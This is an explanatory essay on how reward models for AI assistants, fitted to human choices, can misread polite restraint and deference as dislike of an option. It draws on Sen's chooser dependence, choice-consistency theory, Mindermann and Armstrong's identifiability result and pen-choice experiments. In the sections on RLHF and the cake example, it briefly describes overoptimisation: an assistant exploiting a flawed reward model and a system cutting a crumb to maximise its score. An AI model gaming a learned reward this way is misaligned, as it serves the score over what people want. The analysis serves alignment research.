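# Reward models that mistake restraint and deference for dislike of an option

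## How a polite refusal becomes training data

A reward model is a statistical model, fitted to human choices or ratings, that gives an option or a response a numerical score. Developers use these scores to train AI assistants and to pick among an assistant's candidate answers, assuming that people prefer whatever scores higher. But choices are a less reliable guide to what people like when manners are involved. People often decline the thing they like best because taking it would be greedy, unfair or rude, and a reward model fitted to those refusals can give that thing a low score for its size, rarity or comfort. Economists were asking how much people's choices reveal about their preferences long before anyone built a reward model.

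In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1997) describes a garden party guest who spots the most comfortable chair but, left to choose, sits somewhere else. The guest would have been delighted if the host had insisted on assigning them that chair. The guest likes the chair just as much in both cases but shows *chooser dependence*, meaning that their ranking of outcomes changes with who does the choosing.

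Sen's other example is a fruit basket. Someone who prefers mangoes to apples leaves the last mango and takes an apple, but takes a mango when the basket holds two. This is *menu dependence*, because the ranking changes with the *menu*, the set of options open to the chooser on one occasion. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, retell an earlier version of Sen's example, with a single apple among several pears, and add a variation in which convention reserves the only mango for older people at the table. *Restraint* is declining the option one likes best because a norm of fairness or politeness counts against taking it. Restraint that leaves the better option, or the choice itself, to someone else is *deference*, as when the mango is left for the elders.

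None of this makes the guest irrational. Sen separates the *culmination outcome*, which is what people end up with (who sits in which chair), from the *comprehensive outcome*, which also includes how they came to have it. The guest ranks comprehensive outcomes consistently: the best is getting the comfortable chair by the host's decision, the next is an ordinary chair, and the last is getting the comfortable chair by dashing across the lawn. Sen concludes that a theory of maximising can account for such people if it gives up some of the regularities that standard models assume in choices. An observer who writes down only "guest, ordinary chair" has recorded a culmination outcome and can't recover the guest's ranking from that note.

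Sen gives four possible explanations for why the guest holds back. The guest may be protecting a reputation, since people who grab the best seat suffer for it later. The guest may think it wrong to beat others to the chair, a moral commitment that would hold even if nobody were watching. The guest may want to avoid the discomfort of being stared at for rushing to the chair, in which case restraint serves the guest's own immediate welfare. Or the guest may be following a rule of proper behaviour out of habit, without calculation or conscious ethics.

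These four explanations predict different behaviour once the garden empties. A guest who worried about reputation or appearances will probably take the comfortable chair. So will the morally committed guest, unless a latecomer might want it. A guest who acted out of habit may well walk past it again, so habit is the hardest of the four to distinguish from dislike of the chair. In all four cases, though, the guest still counts the chair's comfort in its favour.

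### From choices to scores

Reward models for language models mostly learn from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known such method, annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgments on the output of many language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the reader should check a current source. The annotator preferred the longer answer. Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make thousands of such verdicts probable.

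For that it needs an assumption about how liking turns into choosing. The usual one is the Boltzmann formula, which Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use as a common form for many kinds of feedback. If $C$ is the menu and $r(c)$ the reward of option $c$, the probability that the person chooses $c$ is

$$P(c \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}}.$$

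The number $\beta$ expresses how reliably the person goes for the higher reward. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the person almost always takes the best option on the menu. With only two options, $a$ and $b$, the formula shrinks to

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{e^{\beta r(a)}}{e^{\beta r(a)} + e^{\beta r(b)}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(a) - r(b)]\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

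Setting $\beta$ to 1 only fixes the units of reward, and it gives the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. Lambert (2025) describes this model as the canonical basis for reward models in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves it unchanged. Score differences are therefore *identifiable*, meaning that enough data of this kind would determine their values, but the absolute level of the scores is not.

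The scores are computed from features. An *option feature* is a property an option has regardless of the other options available, such as size, price or colour. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and Liu and colleagues show that fitting the model then amounts to a logistic regression on the feature differences between the chosen and rejected options. In a language model, the features are numbers that the network computes from the prompt and response together (4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B), but the arithmetic is the same. Each comparison moves the weights toward whatever the chosen option had more of. The answer about South Africa was more accurate than its rival, and also longer and more cautious, so this one comparison raises the weight on all three properties. Only other comparisons, in which those properties don't occur together, can show which of them the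 annotator cared about.

Once fitted, the scores go to work in several ways. In reinforcement learning the assistant produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Liu and colleagues write the aim as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the assistant's probability of giving response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same for the assistant before this stage, and the second term charges a price $\tau$ for drifting away from it. The price is there because the reward model is imperfect and an assistant that drifts too far tends to exploit its faults. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, covers two other uses. In rejection sampling, developers generate many responses, rank them by score and train further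 on the best. In best-of-N sampling the assistant's weights stay as they are: the system drafts N responses to a prompt and delivers the one with the top score.

Lambert describes RLHF as one part of what is now a larger training process, which also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The preference stage still handles style and subtler preferences that are hard to quantify, so tact and consideration for others would be trained there if they are trained at all.

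### The cake chooser

Reward learning also draws on choices that nobody meant as feedback. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a person who switches off a robot. Because the person could have let the robot carry on, the robot should infer that whatever it was about to do had a very low reward. That inference is sensible if the robot was heading for disaster. But a robot that reasoned the same way about the guest at the garden party, who could have sat in the comfortable chair and did not, would wrongly infer that the chair has a low reward.

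In a simpler case, a plate holds slices of cake of sizes 1, 2, 3 and so on. The chooser prefers larger slices and takes the largest when alone. When others are waiting, the chooser takes the second largest, which is size 2 from a plate of three and size 3 from a plate of four. Baigent and Gaertner worked out the formal properties of this rule in *Never Choose the Uniquely Largest* (1996). Under the rule, a person picks the second largest option if one option is uniquely the largest, and otherwise picks one of the largest. So if the plate holds two slices of size 3 and nothing bigger, the chooser takes a 3 even in company, just as the mango-lover takes a mango from a basket of two.

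Now suppose that a reward model has size as its only feature, and that all its data come from parties. Take the plates with just two slices on them. On every one the chooser took the smaller slice and left the larger, and the regression has only one way of making that record probable, which is to put a negative weight on size. More data of the same sort will not help. Each further act of politeness strengthens the evidence that large slices are bad. (On longer plates the chooser passes over one bigger slice but also passes over smaller ones, so the evidence pulls both ways and the fitted weight depends on which plates came round.)

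A reward model commits *the misreading* when it treats restraint or deference as dislike of the declined option's features. This happens because the model cannot represent the actual reason for declining. Whether others are waiting is a *context variable*, an input that describes the situation rather than the option. Bhattacharyya and colleagues mention a diner who orders cold salad in hot weather and hot soup in cold weather. Someone who knew about the weather would not infer from a summer of orders that the diner dislikes soup. Adding the context variable as another term in the weighted sum would not change the fit, because it has the same value for both slices and cancels out of the score difference. The variable has to change the weight on size. Reward models for language models take the prompt as an input and could in principle learn such an interaction, provided the prompt mentions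 the people waiting.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose one thing over another, a subjective liking for it, or a judgment that it is best all things considered. When others are waiting, the cake chooser is disposed to take the second largest slice and judges that choice best, but likes the largest slice more. A negative weight on size summarises the disposition fairly well, at least when there are two slices on the plate, and will keep predicting what the chooser does in that situation. But it is false as a description of what the chooser likes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more generally that alignment methods tend to treat preferences as independent of context and social norms, and the cake is a simple case in which that assumption leads to an error.

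The reward model's error causes harm in situations that differ from the parties it was trained on. If a plate holds two equally large slices and a small one, the model scores the small slice highest, although the chooser would take a large one. A system that cuts the cake itself and strongly optimises for the score will cut a crumb, smaller than anything the chooser ever took. This is known as *overoptimisation*: pushing a learned reward so high that what people actually want gets worse. An assistant that brings cake to the chooser alone at home will bring the smallest slice, even though nobody else is affected.

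### Distaste, news and mistakes

All of this assumes that the guest likes large slices. Another guest may take the smaller of two slices because they find large ones sickly, and for that guest the negative weight on size is correct. The two guests leave identical records at parties with two slices, but they behave differently in other situations. The guest who dislikes large slices also takes the small one when alone or when there are two large ones on the plate, and is not delighted when the host serves them the largest.

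People seem to distinguish norms from desires fairly readily when they watch others. In an experiment described in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019), participants judged that a person was more likely to return their tray after a meal if a norm required it, whether or not that person wanted to. But their judgments also counted against a model in which desires are independent of norms, so they did not treat the two as wholly separate. A person can come to want to follow a rule of manners, which makes the line between restraint and taste less sharp than the cake example suggests.

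A menu can also give information about the options on it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues recall a diner, invented by Luce and Raiffa in 1957, who orders fish when the choice is steak or fish but switches to steak on hearing that the kitchen also has snails and frog's legs. The diner reasons that only good restaurants serve those, and that a good restaurant will cook a decent steak. The diner's standard, a decent steak, stayed the same, and the longer menu only gave information about whether the steak would meet it. With restraint, the standard itself depends on the menu, because nobody can tell whether a mango is the last one without looking at the rest of the basket. The difference matters for a reward model because refusals sometimes do reveal a fault in an option. If the one large slice left at the end of a party has gone untouched because it looks stale, the fault is its staleness, not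 its size.

Restraint also differs from plain error. The $\beta$ in the Boltzmann formula allows for slips, such as misjudging the slices by candlelight. Random slips bring the choice probabilities closer together without reversing the order of the scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stress that much human error is systematic. Framing effects, loss aversion and anchoring push choices in a consistent direction, so they can skew a fitted reward consistently, as politeness does. But people who learn they have made a mistake usually want to take it back. A cake chooser who is told that there was a bigger slice on the plate will say that this was the reason for leaving it. A developer who treated the restraint as human bias and corrected for it would recover the chooser's liking for large slices, but would also have an assistant that takes the largest slice in front of everyone waiting.

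## What formal results show about fitting a reward to polite choices

The cake chooser behaves sensibly but violates conditions that economists long considered the minimum requirements for rational choice. A reward model that gives each option a fixed score, and predicts that people choose the highest-scoring one, can reproduce only choices that meet those conditions.

### Consistency when the menu changes

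*Contraction consistency*, which Sen calls property alpha, is about menus that shrink. If a person chooses an option from a menu and some of the other options then disappear, the person should still choose it. Writing $C(S)$ for the options a person is willing to choose from menu $S$,

$$x \in C(S) \ \text{ and } \ x \in T \subseteq S \quad \Rightarrow \quad x \in C(T).$$

Anyone who chooses by going down a fixed ranking obeys the condition, because the highest-ranked option in a set is also the highest-ranked in any smaller set that includes it. In the same way, the tallest person in a country is also the tallest person in their own town. Bhattacharyya and colleagues, who call the condition Chernoff's condition, count it among the weakest requirements in the literature.

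The *weak axiom of revealed preference*, which the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, also covers menus that merely overlap. Under the axiom, a person who takes $x$ and rejects $y$ on one occasion never takes $y$ on another occasion when $x$ is available.

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* is a name for several related conditions. The version that matters for reward models is about probabilities: how often a person picks $a$ relative to $b$ must not depend on what else is on the menu. The Boltzmann formula has this built in, because the sum in the denominator is the same for both options and cancels:

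$$\frac{P(a \mid C)}{P(b \mid C)} = e^{\beta[r(a) - r(b)]}.$$

A developer who uses the formula with scores that depend only on the option has therefore assumed the condition before looking at any data.

A mango-lover takes a mango from a basket of two mangoes and two apples, but switches to an apple if one mango is removed. This violates contraction consistency, which requires the person to take the remaining mango. It also violates the weak axiom, because the person chooses a mango over an apple from the first basket and an apple over a mango from the second.

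No ranking of fruit that ignores the menu can produce both of the mango-lover's choices, because the larger basket requires mango to rank above apple and the smaller basket requires the reverse. In Theorems 3.1 to 3.3 of the 1997 paper, Sen shows more generally that choices based on a ranking that ignores the menu pass consistency tests of this kind, while choices based on a ranking that varies with the menu can fail them.

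A reward model's scores rank the options, so the limit applies to a model of any size. Even a neural network with billions of weights, if it scores each fruit by its own features, must score mangoes above apples, below them or level with them. If the data contain equally many baskets of each kind, such a model fits best under the Boltzmann formula, with $\beta = 1$, when it scores mangoes about 0.35 higher than apples. It then gives a probability of about 0.59 to the kind of fruit the person takes from each basket, though the person takes that kind every time.

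In this case politeness makes the score less accurate but doesn't make it indicate dislike. Sen's theorems show that a menu-independent reward must get some choices wrong, but the direction of the error depends on which menus are in the data.

The consistency conditions are also poor at detecting the problem, because reward models learn mostly from pairs, and pairs give these conditions almost nothing to check. Removing one option from a pair leaves no choice, and two different pairs never share both options. The cake chooser therefore passes every test when each plate holds two slices. The conflict appears only on plates with more slices, when the chooser who took size 1 from {1, 2} takes size 2 from {1, 2, 3}.

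### Is the last mango a different option?

The obvious reply is that the two baskets offered different options, because taking the last mango is a different act from taking a mango while another stays in the basket. A person can consistently rank taking an apple above taking the last mango but below taking a mango when another remains.

Sen agrees that people care about such differences, which is why he separates comprehensive outcomes from culmination outcomes. He objects to redescribing options without limit, because if any difference between two menus can count as a difference between the options on them, the consistency conditions no longer rule anything out.

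Bhattacharyya and colleagues prove this for the extreme case, in which the description of each option includes the whole menu. "An apple from a tray with one apple and ten pears" and "an apple from a tray with two apples and ten pears" are then separate options. Since every option belongs to only one menu, a violation is logically impossible. Even someone who chose from each tray by rolling a die would pass. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, give the same construction. They conclude that we can test whether a person follows a ranking only together with a claim about what the options are, which economists usually leave unstated.

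Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose a course between the two extremes. For each fruit, the theorist groups the baskets containing it by the features relevant to the norm. If the norm is "do not take the last one of its kind", baskets with a single apple form one group and baskets with several apples form another. An option is then a fruit together with its group, such as "an apple, the last one". If all baskets go into one group, the result is the standard theory. If every basket is its own group, the result is the empty theory of the previous paragraph. Between these extremes, the conditions can still fail. For example, someone who leaves the last mango in a basket that also holds two apples, but takes it when two pears are added, is inconsistent even after the options are redescribed.

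Bhattacharyya and colleagues stress, however, that a theorist can sort the baskets into these groups only by already knowing that the person cares about a norm and which norm it is. The norm might cover only apples, or it might cover mangoes only when older people are at the table, and each version would group the baskets differently. Without knowing the norm, an observer who sees a violation cannot tell from the choices alone whether the person is incoherent or the options have been described badly.

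Developers face the same decision when they choose what information to give a reward model. If the input describes only the option, the model has to treat the last mango like any other. If the input records every detail of the occasion, the model can fit any record of choices, but the fit gives no guidance about the next occasion, which will differ in some detail. A useful input includes only some of these details, and choosing them requires knowledge of manners that the scores do not contain.

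### Putting the norm into the model

Several economists have modeled the norm explicitly and kept the person's liking for fruit or cake as an ordinary ranking. Baigent and Gaertner do this by applying the cake chooser's rule to that ranking. An observer who assumes this rule draws the opposite conclusion from the party data to the one a standard regression would give. When the chooser takes size 1 from {1, 2}, the observer infers that the chooser ranks size 2 higher.

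This works for cake because nearly everyone at the party wants the bigger slice. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, object that it does not carry over to a basket with one apple and one orange. A guest who prefers apples would have to take the orange, which isn't polite if everyone else at the table prefers oranges. Other norms need their own rules. Bossert and Suzumura mention work by Gaertner and Xu on a reader who would pick the government's newspaper from a full news-stand, but buys nothing once the government has banned all the others. The newspaper may be the same as before, but the reader is protesting against the ban.

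Bossert and Suzumura's own model can express any norm that takes the form of a prohibition. It represents the norm as a list of pairs, each containing a menu and an option that one must not choose from it. In their version of Sen's fruit basket, a guest can take nothing ($x$) or the only apple ($y$) on one day, and on another day there is also a second apple ($z$). The list's only entry forbids $y$ on the menu $\{x, y\}$. The guest takes nothing on the first day and apple $y$ on the other. A ranking accounts for this behaviour if it places each choice at least as high as every other option the norm *permits* on that menu.

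In the standard theory, choosing $x$ when $y$ is available reveals that $x$ is at least as good as $y$. In Bossert and Suzumura's theory, it reveals this only if the norm permitted choosing $y$. Their three theorems restate the classical tests for rationality under this condition. One test allows the underlying ranking to be any relation, another requires a relation with no cycle that contains a strict preference, and the third requires a full ordering. If the norm prohibits nothing, all three reduce to the classical theory.

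In practice, someone fitting a reward should first remove the forbidden options from the menu. When the cake chooser takes 2 from {1, 2, 3} in company, the norm forbids size 3, so the choice counts as 2 over 1 and is evidence of a liking for size. When the chooser takes 1 from {1, 2}, only one option is permitted, so the choice is no evidence about size. Baigent and Gaertner's rule would interpret that same choice as a liking for large slices, and a standard regression would interpret it as a dislike. An observer who removes the wrong options will make other errors, which researchers have studied by simulating learners that misjudge the menu.

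Bhattacharyya and colleagues find the prohibition model too strict, because its choosers never break the norm. Someone who is very fond of mangoes and has not eaten one for five years may well take the last one, while still leaving the last pear. The list of forbidden options must also not be made up to fit the choices. If an observer can forbid, on every menu, whatever the person did not take, the model can explain any behaviour and is therefore empty, as it is when options can be redescribed without limit.

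Dietrich and List offer a more flexible model, in which a person sees each option as a bundle of properties and ranks the bundles. Some properties belong to the option itself, such as being big. Others are relational and depend on the option and the menu together, such as being the last fruit of its kind. Their character Polite Pauline cares about size and about the relational property "polite", which a fruit has if it is not the last one of its kind. Pauline's ranking runs

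$$\{\text{big, polite}\} > \{\text{medium, polite}\} > \{\text{small, polite}\} > \{\text{big}\} > \{\text{medium}\} > \{\text{small}\}.$$

Pauline takes a small apple when offered two small apples and one big banana. In the ranking, Pauline still prefers big fruit to small, and the same ranking applies to every basket. It also allows a mango enthusiast to rank the last mango above an apple taken out of politeness.

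Dietrich and List also allow the context to change which properties a person cares about. In their example, weak-willed William is as polite as Pauline until a chocolate-covered pear appears in the basket. Its smell makes him forget his manners, and he takes the biggest fruit. Dietrich and List prove that a set of choices has an explanation of this general kind if and only if the person treats options with the same properties alike and chooses coherently among bundles of properties. Choices can fail this test when the list of candidate properties is short and plausible, but any set of choices passes if the list includes properties such as "being this fruit in this basket".

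Even with a sensible list, more than one explanation may fit the same choices, and Dietrich and List note that these explanations can predict different choices in new contexts. Suppose all the data on the cake chooser come from two-slice plates in company. Company may make the chooser want smaller slices, or the chooser may always want a larger slice but avoid taking the single largest. Only the second explanation predicts a large slice from a plate with two equally large slices and a small one. To decide between such explanations, Dietrich and List suggest preferring properties that make an observable difference to choice, looking for the more economical explanation, and using evidence other than choices, such as what people say about their reasons.

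### The cake example in numbers

The error in a fitted reward depends on the plates offered and the company present in the data. The cake chooser is simple enough to calculate this error by hand. The calculations below use the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$ and start with a reward that is linear in size, $r(s) = ws$.

**(a) One plate of three.** Suppose the chooser always has company and always sees the plate {1, 2, 3}, and so always takes 2. The model gives that choice the probability

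$$P(2) = \frac{e^{2w}}{e^{w} + e^{2w} + e^{3w}} = \frac{1}{e^{-w} + 1 + e^{w}}.$$

The denominator is smallest at $w = 0$, so the fitted weight is 0 and every slice gets a probability of one third. This is the same fit we would get for someone who doesn't care about size, even though this person clearly likes some sizes more than others and follows a strict rule.

The fitted weight is zero only because the slice the chooser took, size 2, happens to be the average size on the plate. In this kind of model, the best weight makes the average slice the model predicts equal to the average slice the chooser took. From {1, 2, 3, 4}, the chooser takes 3, which is above the average of 2.5, and the fitted weight is about +0.42. The positive weight correctly reflects that the chooser likes larger slices, but the model gives its highest score to size 4, the slice the chooser leaves for somebody else.

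A developer who distrusts the zero might let the reward curve, with $r(s) = ws + qs^2$. The model can now score size 2 above both of its neighbours, and the fit keeps improving as the peak gets sharper. Any quadratic with that property peaks between 1.5 and 2.5, so from {2, 3, 4} the model picks 2, where the chooser takes 3. The model represents a rule about a slice's rank on the plate as a preference for slices of size 2. A more flexible curve would not help, because the choice from the first plate requires $r(2) > r(3)$ and the choice from {2, 3, 4} requires the reverse.

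**(b) Pairs.** Now suppose every plate holds two slices that differ by one unit, and the chooser takes the smaller one 80% of the time. The smaller slice outscores the larger by $-w$, so

$$\sigma(-w) = 0.8, \qquad w = -\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = -\ln 4 \approx -1.39.$$

The model correctly predicts the frequency of each choice on plates like these, so a developer who tested it on more of the same would find nothing wrong. But from {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, it predicts size 1 with a probability of 75% and gives about 1% to size 4, which the chooser takes in company. Each extra unit of size divides the odds by 4, so the model favors size 1 over size 5 by 256 to 1, though the chooser never faced that pair.

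**(c) Mixed company.** A percentage like the 80% above can lump together quite different occasions. Suppose others are present for 70% of the pairs, and the chooser always takes the smaller slice then and always takes the larger one when alone. A model without a context variable sees only that the chooser took the larger slice 30% of the time, and arrives at

$$w = \ln\frac{0.3}{0.7} \approx -0.85.$$

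The fitted reward predicts that the chooser, when alone, will take the larger slice three times in ten, when in fact the chooser would take it every time. If others had been present for 90% of the pairs, the weight would have been about −2.20. At 50% it would have been 0, and at 30% it would have been +0.85. The chooser's appetite is the same in every case, so the weight reflects only how often others were present.

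A context variable can repair this. Let $c$ be 1 when others are present and 0 when the chooser is alone, and let the reward be

$$r(s, c) = ws + vsc.$$

For slices one unit apart, the larger outscores the smaller by $w$ when the chooser is alone and by $w + v$ in company. Choices from both situations therefore determine both weights. If the chooser slips one time in ten in either situation, the fit gives $w \approx 2.20$ and $v \approx -4.39$, which is a liking for large slices that company more than cancels. (This model still picks size 1 from a plate of five in company, because its total weight on size is negative there. To predict size 4 it would need a relational property, such as being the largest slice on the plate.)

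If all the data come from parties, $c$ is always 1 and only the sum $w + v$ affects the predictions. With the 80% from (b), the sum is −1.39. A chooser who dislikes large slices whoever is present ($w = -1.39$, $v = 0$) fits the data as well as one who loves large slices but holds back in company ($w = 2$, $v = -3.39$). Because only the sum is identifiable, a developer who needs $w$ has to find evidence from outside parties.

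Training will still return some value for $w$. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent changes them by equal amounts, because the inputs $s$ and $sc$ are identical when $c$ is always 1. Both end at about −0.69. The resulting model predicts that the chooser, alone at home, will take the smaller slice two times out of three. None of the data were about the chooser alone, and this prediction comes entirely from the weights' starting values.

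### Why simplicity does not settle it

At the party, preferring the simpler explanation, as scientists often do, would break the tie in favour of the wrong answer. A model with a single non-zero weight, either $w$ or $v$, can fit the data, but it includes no liking for large slices. The explanation with both a liking and a norm needs both weights to be non-zero.

In 2018, Mindermann and Armstrong showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the difficulty is much more general. They split a person into a reward $R$, which is what the person wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and habits. The observer sees only the behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$, and has to infer both $R$ and $p$ from it. They give the observer the best possible chance by assuming that it knows what the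 person would do in every situation. For the cake chooser, this would include the choice made from every plate, in company and alone.

Without further assumptions, any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because for any reward there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour. Using an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Mindermann and Armstrong show that a system that maximises a reward compatible with the behaviour may still score very badly on the person's real reward. The possible loss is at least half the largest loss that any policy could cause under any reward.

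The paper's main contribution is to show that its result still holds when the learner is allowed to prefer simple hypotheses, which usually makes results of this type disappear. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They then construct absurd explanations that are about as short as any explanation can be. In one, the person wants nothing, and the planner is a record of what they do. In another, the person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they do, and always chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. Applied to the cake chooser, this second explanation would make taking the second largest slice in company a goal in itself, unrelated to any liking for cake. These explanations are so short because they contain little beyond the information needed to reproduce the behaviour, which any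 explanation must contain.

The result most relevant to restraint is that any explanation that fits the behaviour still fits if both the reward and the planner are reversed, so that the planner seeks low reward where it used to seek high reward. The reversal adds only a few instructions to the program. In the Boltzmann formula, changing the signs of both $\beta$ and $w$ likewise leaves the behaviour unchanged, because they affect the probabilities only through their product.

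The reversed explanation describes a person who reliably does what they like least. That would be bizarre for most behaviour, but it is good manners when someone in company chooses between two slices of cake. The polite chooser likes large slices and takes the slice they like less. The misreading is that they dislike large slices and take the one they like more. A preference for short programs hardly distinguishes these two explanations.

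Mindermann and Armstrong prove only part of this. They show that the absurd explanations are close to the shortest possible and that a reward and its opposite are about equally simple, provided the programming language can briefly express steps such as reversing a sign. In a language designed for the purpose, the correct explanation could be a single character. The mirror-image problem depends only on these proven results. They also conjecture, and argue informally, that the explanation people would accept as correct is much longer than the absurd ones. A realistic account of human choice would have to include, for example, why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures, and even the same person on different days, also disagree about which choices are rational.

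They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about rewards or planners that no amount of observation can supply. People evidently share some of these, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. One is that people who are alone mostly take what they like, which is why watching the cake chooser eat alone seems to show what they prefer. Another is that a guest who says "I would have loved that chair" is usually telling the truth. The Boltzmann formula with a positive $\beta$ is also a normative assumption. It suits the solitary eater well enough, but at a party it leads to the misreading unless the model represents the norm.

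A reward model built on a language model learns from a small sample of choices, whereas Mindermann and Armstrong's observer knows all of a person's behaviour. But the reward model has more to draw on than a preference for short programs, because the underlying network has already learned from a vast amount of text, including stories, advice columns and etiquette guides in which people explain why they left the last piece. That text could supply the missing assumptions. Whether training on pairs of responses makes use of them, and how often the people comparing responses are exercising restraint, are empirical questions. The theorems and the cake arithmetic show that a reward can fit polite choices perfectly and still be wrong about what the chooser likes, but not how often trained systems learn such a reward.

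## What experiments with people show about restraint and taste

Psychologists have been running the cake example as an experiment since the 1990s, with pens instead of cake. One influential account of the early results probably mistook deference for taste. Later experiments kept the same pens but changed the situation, and measured how much of the apparent taste remained.

### The odd pen out

In a study published in 1999, the psychologists Kim and Markus offered travellers at an airport a pen as thanks for filling in a short survey. Each traveller chose from five pens that differed only in colour, with one or two in one colour and the rest in another. Among 56 travellers, 74% of the European Americans took a pen in the less common colour, compared with 24% of the East Asians. Kim and Markus attributed the gap to a difference in preference, arguing that people come to like what their culture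 values, so Americans like the unusual pen and East Asians like the usual one.

Yamagishi, Hashimoto and Schug (2008), in *Preferences Versus Strategies as Explanations for Culture-Specific Behavior*, offered a different explanation. Someone who takes the only orange pen leaves none for anybody else, and others may resent it. Being resented is more harmful where people can't easily replace lost friends or groups, so it makes sense to play safe there when it is unclear whether anyone minds. The only loss is sometimes getting a pen in the wrong colour. This explanation is close to the first of Sen's four, protecting a reputation. If it is right, Japanese students would like the uniquely coloured pen as much as Americans do, and would take it once nobody could object.

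Fifty-five students in Japan and 50 in the United States imagined choosing among one odd pen and four common ones in four situations. When the description was as vague as the situation at the airport, 53% of the Japanese and 70% of the Americans chose the odd pen. When the students imagined being the first of five people to choose, the Americans' rate fell to about the Japanese rate, which barely changed. When they imagined choosing last, with five pens still left, 70.9% of the Japanese and 72.0% of the Americans chose the odd one. The rates were almost the same when they imagined buying a pen in a shop.

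The two groups therefore differed only when the situation was vague. The Japanese students treated that situation much like choosing first, and the Americans much like choosing last. About three in ten of each group still wanted a common colour when they had no one to consider, so some choices of common pens reflect taste.

All of these choices were hypothetical, and every student read the four situations in the same order, which could have hinted at the answer the researchers expected. To test for this, Yamagishi and colleagues gave 53 other Japanese participants just one situation each. Of those who imagined choosing first, 38% chose the odd pen, compared with 62% of those who imagined choosing last.

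In another study, 654 Japanese students taking part in 12 different experiments each chose a real pen to keep. For 406 of them, the experimenter held out the cup of pens, and the other 248 found it on a desk in a private booth. Students took the odd pen more often in private, and less often if they had just played a game in which other players could see their moves. Both effects were small (about 0.09 and 0.08 on a scale where 1 is a perfect association). The experimenter's presence made no difference to students who had just played a monitored game. Other differences between the 12 experiments may also have affected the students' choices.

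When students chose a real pen in front of the experimenter, 63% of 30 Americans took the one that differed from the rest, compared with 35% of 126 Japanese students. The experiment with real pens shows that an audience affects Japanese students' choices, but no Americans chose in private. The finding that the two nationalities choose alike when nobody could mind therefore comes from imagined choices.

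A defender of the original account could say that a preference for conformity is about how one stands with other people, so it shows only in front of them. That reply gives up the idea that East Asians simply like common pens. A reward model that scores the pen without accounting for the audience would still learn from the vague situation that Japanese students are roughly indifferent to the odd pen, and it would underestimate how often they buy it in a shop.

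Otterbring, Bhatnagar and Folwarczny (2022) repeated the comparison with 729 people in *Selecting the special or choosing the common?* They asked participants online to imagine four orange pens and a green one, and to choose one. Of the participants born in the United States, 62.5% chose the green pen, compared with 50% of those born in China. The difference is in the same direction as in 1999, but the effect size is 0.12 rather than 0.52. FORRT's *Studies published in the 1990s*, part of a database of replications, lists one replication of the 1999 paper and classifies it as a success.

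The American rate had not changed reliably while the rate in the Asian group had doubled, so Otterbring and colleagues suggest that Western values have spread to China through global media and economic growth. They acknowledge that their sample may also matter, because the participants born in China answered in English and fewer than half of them were still Chinese nationals. The airport travellers had also taken a gift from a person in front of them, whereas the online question mentioned no giver and nobody else who might want a pen. On Yamagishi's account, this difference alone could have narrowed the gap.

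### Leaving a choice for the next person

In 2013 Van Doesum and two colleagues turned the pen choice into a standard test of *social mindfulness*, their term for noticing what other people may want and taking it into account. The participant picks one of several products on a screen, such as one green apple and two red ones, knowing that a second person will pick from what is left. Researchers count taking a red apple as considerate because it leaves the second person a choice of colours, while taking the green one leaves only red.

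Van Doesum, Murphy and colleagues (2021), in *Social mindfulness and prosociality vary across the globe*, gave this task to people in 31 countries and regions and obtained usable scores from 8,354 of them, mostly students. Each person completed 24 trials, 12 of which had one unique item and two or three identical ones. The other 12 were control trials, with either three identical items or two of each kind, so the participant's pick could not deprive the second person of a choice. The second person was an imaginary stranger whom the participant would never knowingly meet again.

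The control trials stop participants from answering by habit, according to *Social Hostility in Soccer and Beyond*, and hide the purpose of the test, according to *Testing the social mindfulness paradigm*. They can't show whether someone likes unique items, because they contain none. To learn that, researchers have to offer the green apple and the two red ones to someone who knows that nobody will choose next.

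National averages ranged from 46.2% considerate choices in Indonesia to 72.0% in Japan. The ranking does not divide East from West. South Korea and Hong Kong were in the lower third, and countries' scores had no reliable connection with how individualistic they are. (A published correction dealt with wrong labels in a figure and with Singapore's accidental omission from the country-level analyses. Neither changed the conclusions.)

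The Japanese students' average of 72% is not necessarily the share of occasions on which they held back, because people can also take common items by chance. A person who clicks on items at random takes a common one 67% of the time when there are two of them and 75% of the time when there are three. A person who tosses a coin between the colours does so 50% of the time. Every national average lies within or below the range that these two strategies produce, so the averages alone are not evidence of restraint or of a taste for common things. People with higher scores also gave more to others when dividing sums of money, which is better evidence that the test picks up regard for others, although the correlation was modest (0.25).

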